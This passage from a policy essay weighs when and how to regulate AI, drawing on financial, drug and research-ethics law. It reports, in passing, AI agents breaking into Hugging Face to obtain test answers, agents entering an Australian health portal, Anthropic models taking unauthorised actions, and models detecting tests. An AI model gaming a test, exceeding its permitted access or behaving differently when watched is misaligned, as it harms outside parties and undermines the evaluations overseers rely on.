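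John Coffee of Columbia Law School agrees that reform passes only in a crisis but draws the opposite conclusion. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) argues that banks win most political contests because they are few, rich and well organised, while investors are numerous and scattered. A crisis briefly makes the public angry enough to beat the banks, but regulators then apply the law less and less vigorously until legislators start to cut it back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". On this view, bad provisions are a minor problem because the industry gets them removed fairly quickly. The greater danger is that the industry gets good provisions removed too, and an expiry date would give it a scheduled opportunity to do so.

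Six years later, Coffee (2018) offered more evidence in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*. Regulators had drafted elaborate rules on bankers' bonuses under Dodd-Frank but never adopted them, and Congress and the agencies had weakened other parts of the act.

Romano replies that it is odd for Coffee to say both that the normal process is good at repairing a law's flaws and that it guts the law for the industry's benefit. She also thinks he exaggerates the weakness of the industry's opponents, who include trade unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers. She expects that banks would find a public review with hearings harder to control than quiet negotiations with a regulator.

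Her first point is less damaging than it looks, because a strong lobby could remove the useful rules along with the foolish ones. Coffee and Romano also disagree about what counts as quick. Coffee stresses that regulators relaxed the rule on internal controls for smaller companies in 2006, after four years, while Romano stresses that Congress took eight years to act.

Romano's own evidence suggests that rules written without a crisis can also turn out badly. Central bankers negotiated Basel II, the international capital rules for banks, over six years, with plenty of expertise and no public clamour. The rules relied on banks' own estimates of risk and favoured mortgages, and she thinks they helped cause the 2008 crisis. She attributes their flaws partly to politics and partly to how fast finance changes. AI changes at least as fast, so rules that experts write calmly in advance could also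 fit it badly.

Who bears the burden of a rule probably affects whether it lasts more than either theory allows. Dodd-Frank's costs fell on a few powerful firms, which fought back. The burden of research review fell on thousands of separate researchers and on patients who never knew what they had lost, and the rules hardly changed for decades. The 1962 drug law doesn't fit this pattern well, because drug companies are organised and paid for the trials, yet the law survived. Coffee says that nobody could seek the repeal of mutual fund regulation after a scandal as vivid as Bernard Madoff's fraud. The drug law probably survived for the same reason, since few politicians would have wanted to explain why they were undoing a law passed in response to thalidomide.

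Duties on frontier developers seem more likely to weaken than to become entrenched, because they would fall on a handful of very rich companies and the break-in at Hugging Face produced no pictures like those of the thalidomide children. Coffee thought in 2018 that the European Union was better protected against this kind of retreat, because lobbyists there can't win by capturing one party. That looks less certain now that the EU has postponed its high-risk AI rules.

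The usefulness of an expiry date also depends on which part of the law it applies to. Roll Call reported that the June draft of the main House bill on AI had an expiry date, but it applied to the override of state laws.

### A fixed threshold over eighteen months

A definition that relies on a threshold can go out of date even if nobody lobbies against it. Dodd-Frank placed banks under close supervision once they had $50 billion in assets, which Coffee thinks was probably too low. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion eight years later, in 2018, and he thinks that may be too high.

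AI moves much faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI, has been falling about 13-fold a year. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. At that rate, the cost would fall about 47-fold (13^1.5) over those 18 months.

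Suppose Congress wanted to regulate everyone with a system able to find serious software flaws, and a year's use of such a system cost $1 million on the day the law passed. Congress might apply the law to anyone spending at least that much. By the time the duties began, the same ability would cost about $21,000, and the law would miss most of the people who had it. Romano's review after five years would come far too late to fix this. If the cost kept falling at the same rate, it would have fallen about 370,000-fold by then, although that rate is unlikely to hold for so long.

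The 47-fold figure is much less relevant to the thresholds legislators have chosen. California's law and the July text of the FRONTIER Act both base their thresholds on the number of computing operations used to train a model, while Epoch AI's estimate is of the cost of getting a given result from a finished model. A company can cut that cost with cheaper chips or more efficient software without changing how the model was trained. So a threshold of 10²⁶ operations does not become 47 times too high in 18 months.

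A threshold based on computing power can still become outdated in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to train models above the threshold, including some whose models are far less capable than the leading ones. Better training methods may also let a company build a dangerous model below it. A law can reduce both problems by letting officials move the threshold without waiting for Congress, and California's expert report accepted such thresholds on that condition. Thresholds based on revenue, such as the $500 million in California's law, are less sensitive to the price of computing, but they measure a company's size rather than what its model can do.

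## Whether AI rules should wait for harm

Legislators who expect their definitions to go out of date within a couple of years have some reason to wait until they know more. The British academic David Collingridge described the difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows which changes it needs. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge wanted governments to favor decisions they could easily correct, rather than wait.

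### The argument for waiting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, have made perhaps the most careful argument against early restrictions. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that people will adopt gradually and keep under control. They think organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has behaved well in less important ones, so people should discover dangerous faults early. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it tried to steal them, people would shut it down and redesign it.

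Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals disastrous for people, a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the assumptions behind the catastrophe stories hold for real systems.

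Until then, they argue, governments can't calculate whether a restriction is worth its cost. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. The rule is worth having if the disaster has more than a 0.1% chance of happening each year. But forecasters' estimates of AI risk often differ by factors of ten or more, and there are no similar past events or precise model to check them against. If one forecaster estimates 0.01% and another estimates 1%, the rule is worth its cost under the second estimate but not the first.

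This is a good objection to anyone who presents such a calculation as settled, but it doesn't favour waiting, because the risk of waiting depends on the same unknown number. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a further argument, which is that a state should not limit people's liberty on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone worried about catastrophe could reply that a company that builds a dangerous model also imposes on everyone else a controversial belief that the model is safe enough.

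In the meantime, they want governments to build resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, suggests using AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of hospitals, schools and power grids. It also suggests better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It points out that computer worms were defeated by software companies paying people to report flaws and getting better at fixing them, not by restricting access to computers.

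The same essay calls a government intervention "extraordinary" when officials act before the harm has occurred, restrict the makers of a tool instead of the people who misuse it, and bypass the normal process of governing. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a government that neglected resilience would be driven to such measures. A month later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models, a measure that meets all three criteria.

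The events of the summer give Narayanan and Kapoor less support on how faults are discovered. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, much like the robot stealing the paperclips. As they would expect, this happened during testing and the company reacted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. But the test itself harmed Hugging Face, an outsider, and trial and error protects the public only if the trials are contained.

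*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but disputes that this makes AI a normal technology. Its author still suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor have the right policies, because avoiding delays in developing defences matters even more with an abnormal technology.

Their argument does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI is already causing, such as deepfakes, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. The argument therefore gives legislators little reason to delay a law on chatbots and suicide.

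### Why proof may come too late

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the problem the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report takes no side on policy, and people with quite different views worked on it. Narayanan was a senior adviser, and the writers included Kapoor and Stephen Casper, who has argued strongly against waiting for proof.

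In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Some evidence may also be falsely reassuring. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

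Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much proof makes the proof harder to get. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also learn more about harms that are easy to measure. They can readily spot a model that insults an ethnic group, but may miss subtler prejudices in the words it associates with that group. A good record can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

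Casper and colleagues are most suspicious of industries that ask for more evidence. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The tobacco case shows that an industry can misuse the demand for proof, but it is weaker evidence that the demand is wrong for AI. The proof about tobacco existed by 1965, because the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas nobody has yet observed an AI catastrophe. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the seventeen people who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had undisclosed ties to companies. Those ties are relevant, but people can ask for evidence without wanting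 to delay rules. Two of the seventeen, Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, later worked on California's 2025 report, which accepted simulations and the history of other technologies as evidence.

Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what companies may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is process regulation. They concede that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most powerful models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the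 15 and the United States only one, a government AI safety institute.

They answer the complaint about burdens by saying that paperwork is far less burdensome than a ban and that the leading companies had already promised to do much of it. They also respond to the fear that light rules will lead to heavy ones, saying this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

The second reply is too optimistic, given the history of research review. Committee approval is mostly a process rule, and it became much more burdensome after 1998 without any new legislation from Congress. Institutions can expand process rules to protect themselves, whatever the evidence shows.

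Narayanan and Kapoor and the people who fear an AI catastrophe agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor include incident reporting and whistleblower protection among the policies that would help however AI turns out. The two sides disagree mainly over licences and limits on who may have powerful models.

### Whether a warning shot would help

Some people who want strict rules expect to get them only after a warning shot. In early June 2026, technology and policy specialists at a Dublin conference for privacy and AI governance professionals discussed which shock governments could not ignore. Bracy (2026) reports in *AI risks are here* that they considered AI-enabled cyberattacks, harm to children and failures of critical infrastructure. Simon MacDougall of ZoomInfo, who introduced the discussion, said it was "not always the biggest event that drives new regulation",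 because timing, public pressure and media reaction also matter.

Gill Whitehead, a visiting policy fellow at Oxford, thought society had a "very low tolerance for harm to children" and that more incidents would lead to more regulation. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute was less sure that the evidence would appear in time. The case for action on social media had depended on whistleblowers and internal company studies, and chatbot conversations are even harder to study because they are usually private.

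Within seven weeks there was a cyber incident of the kind the panel had discussed, the break-in at Hugging Face. People in the industry reacted strongly. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Fortune (2026) reports that the wave of incidents prompted the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents had done things that "would be crimes if committed by a human", and he called for immediate action. But Congress had passed no law by early December, whereas the deaths of two teenagers had helped bring about state laws on chatbots. This contrast fits Whitehead's view of which harms people will tolerate.

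Some sceptics on LessWrong attribute the difference to who was harmed. One AI company's agents had hacked another AI company, which most people could regard as the companies' own problem. Many more people would have demanded rules if the agents had disrupted a hospital or an airport. Australia's response is consistent with this view. The agents there got into a public health portal, and the government soon planned tougher measures. The sceptics also cite the screening of DNA orders. The industry supports compulsory screening, but a bill to require it sat in committee for more than seven months. The sceptics think this is because no recent terrorist has exploited the gap.

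Governments sometimes act before many people have been hurt. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Agreement was easier because scientists had reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica two years earlier and manufacturers could find affordable substitutes. A frightening discovery may be enough to prompt action when the remedy is cheap, as incident reporting would be for AI, but limiting how capable models may become would be expensive.

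A shock can also produce a bad bill. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a law whose first draft would have banned distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. The delay improved the bill, because the version that eventually passed, according to the Knight Institute essay of May 2026, covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. A rushed AI law might have a similar flaw, especially if campaigners follow the advice, also found on LessWrong, to publicise the incidents that best support the policies they already want.

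Anyone who counts on a warning shot has to assume that it will come before a catastrophe and that the public will hear about it. The RubyGems and Medicare incidents became public only months after they happened.

### Preparing before the event

One response is to prepare the rules and institutions in advance. Mackenzie Arnold, managing director for American policy at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), said in August that companies' voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" (LawAI, 2026). Arnold wanted compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate serious cases and more information about how companies use models internally, all "in place before the next major incident". Europe's reporting duty could help the US government in the meantime. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act lets European regulators share what they learn with their American counterparts.

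Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the same institute call their version of this strategy "radical optionality". They want governments to quickly build the expertise, sources of information and legal powers to deal with very powerful AI, while avoiding overregulation for now. They favor starting early mainly because competent institutions take years to build. But officials may misuse powers they hold in reserve. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June relied on an existing power and came without a hearing. Legislators who create emergency powers in advance would be wise to write the safeguards at the same time.

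*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends "adaptive governance", in which institutions act on the best evidence available, state what they don't know and revise their controls as they learn more. Revising the controls is the hard part. Officials took from 2011 to 2017 to revise the Common Rule, even though many researchers wanted it revised.

Companies have tried to settle some decisions in advance through "if-then" commitments, which are promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has adequate safeguards. In 2025 several companies added precautions because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, so the commitments have had some effect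 without a disaster. But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them. There are no standardised outside audits, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept some commitments much better than others.

A legislature could make such conditions binding. LawAI describes an "automatability trigger", under which a safety law would take effect only once AI could cheaply handle compliance. In one example, Congress would ban the export of models with certain dangerous abilities. The ban would begin a month after the Commerce Secretary found that an automated system could identify these models with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%, at a cost of no more than $10,000 per check. This would give supporters of regulation a firm commitment, while opponents would benefit from a delay and lower costs.

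The idea is clever, but its inventors admit that a Secretary who disliked the law could delay the finding. They also assume that an AI too weak to automate compliance probably isn't very dangerous. That may be wrong for cyberattacks, because a model can be good at breaking into computers before any system can reliably classify other models.

A bill that is ready before an incident can pass while people are still paying attention, but somebody has to check whether it fits what happened. None of the three bills before Congress in December would clearly have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. An expiry date like the one Romano proposes would force a later check. Such a date would suit bans and numerical thresholds, which can soon go out of date, better than a duty to report incidents, because any review would need those reports.

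### A Belmont Report for AI

Patton (2025), in *We need a Belmont report for AI*, calls for the United States to limit AI's harms in advance by adopting a statement and legal framework like those behind the Belmont Report on research ethics. Kevin Patton, a philosopher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, says the proposal would need support from many public and private bodies. He thinks it can succeed despite the country's polarisation because the United States was also badly divided when the Belmont Report appeared.

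Patton is right to insist on the legal framework, because the Report's principles did not bind anyone until officials wrote them into regulations. But it would be hard to create a similar commission without a scandal. Congress created the original Commission after the Tuskegee story and a controversy over research on fetuses. Review committees had by then been at work for years, whereas a commission on AI would have no comparable committees to apply its principles. It would also have to design an institution, and the political fight would be over that institution.

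In February 2024, Kristen Greene of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and four co-authors made a more modest proposal. According to NIST, they would apply the three Belmont principles to AI research that uses people's data. On the principle of justice, the Belmont commissioners worried that researchers were putting too many poor people into studies, whereas Greene and her co-authors worry about leaving groups out, because a face recognition system trained mostly on one group works less well on others.

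Consent is the hardest requirement to apply. A company that collects text from the whole internet can't ask everyone who wrote it, just as the army could not have asked everyone in San Francisco. The proposal is also voluntary. Greene and her co-authors recognise that the Common Rule does not bind industry. They would like companies to adopt its principles anyway, but Greene said, "We're not advocating more government regulation." Most of the companies that train the largest models would therefore have no obligation to follow those principles.

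Even a binding version would miss many cases, because the Belmont principles protect people who take part in research. That would help in a case like the Zurich experiment on Reddit. But Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's test in any ordinary sense, and nobody had selected it as a subject.

### Leaving it to the companies

Henry Beecher, whose 1966 article exposed unethical experiments, did not want the government to regulate such research. He told Harvard colleagues in 1958 that in most cases the questions were "much too complex" for rigid rules, and he trusted a responsible investigator more than a consent form. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies likewise made voluntary commitments on safety, transparency and discrimination. Some AI leaders also asked for government rules, but wanted companies to set the terms.

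In both cases the argument is that the people who do the work understand it best. That is often true, but doctors could read about the Tuskegee study in their own journals for decades, and hardly any objected. Their expertise did not help the men in the study when they shared the assumptions of the doctors running it. An AI company that is more careful than its rivals may also lose customers to them, a problem Beecher's investigators mostly did not have.

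AI companies have nevertheless shown some restraint. Anthropic paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions during tests, Axios reported on 1 September (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. According to Fortune, Anthropic and OpenAI were now competing to look attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Anthropic's measures were a form of self-regulation, but they were a reaction to problems that had already occurred.

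No incident prompted Anthropic's next delay, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

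If Amodei's explanation is right, the delay resembles the biologists' pause of 1974, though the summer's incidents were recent and may have influenced the company. Unlike the biologists' pause, which held worldwide, the delay applied to only one company. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

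The estimate depends on a model of AI progress, so the exact number deserves little trust. It also leaves out the delay's main purpose, making the next model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of that work could be worth much more than three days. But a small effect on the overall pace is plausible, since Anthropic and its competitors continued their research. Anthropic can't slow the whole industry alone, and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had asked the government to help with that.
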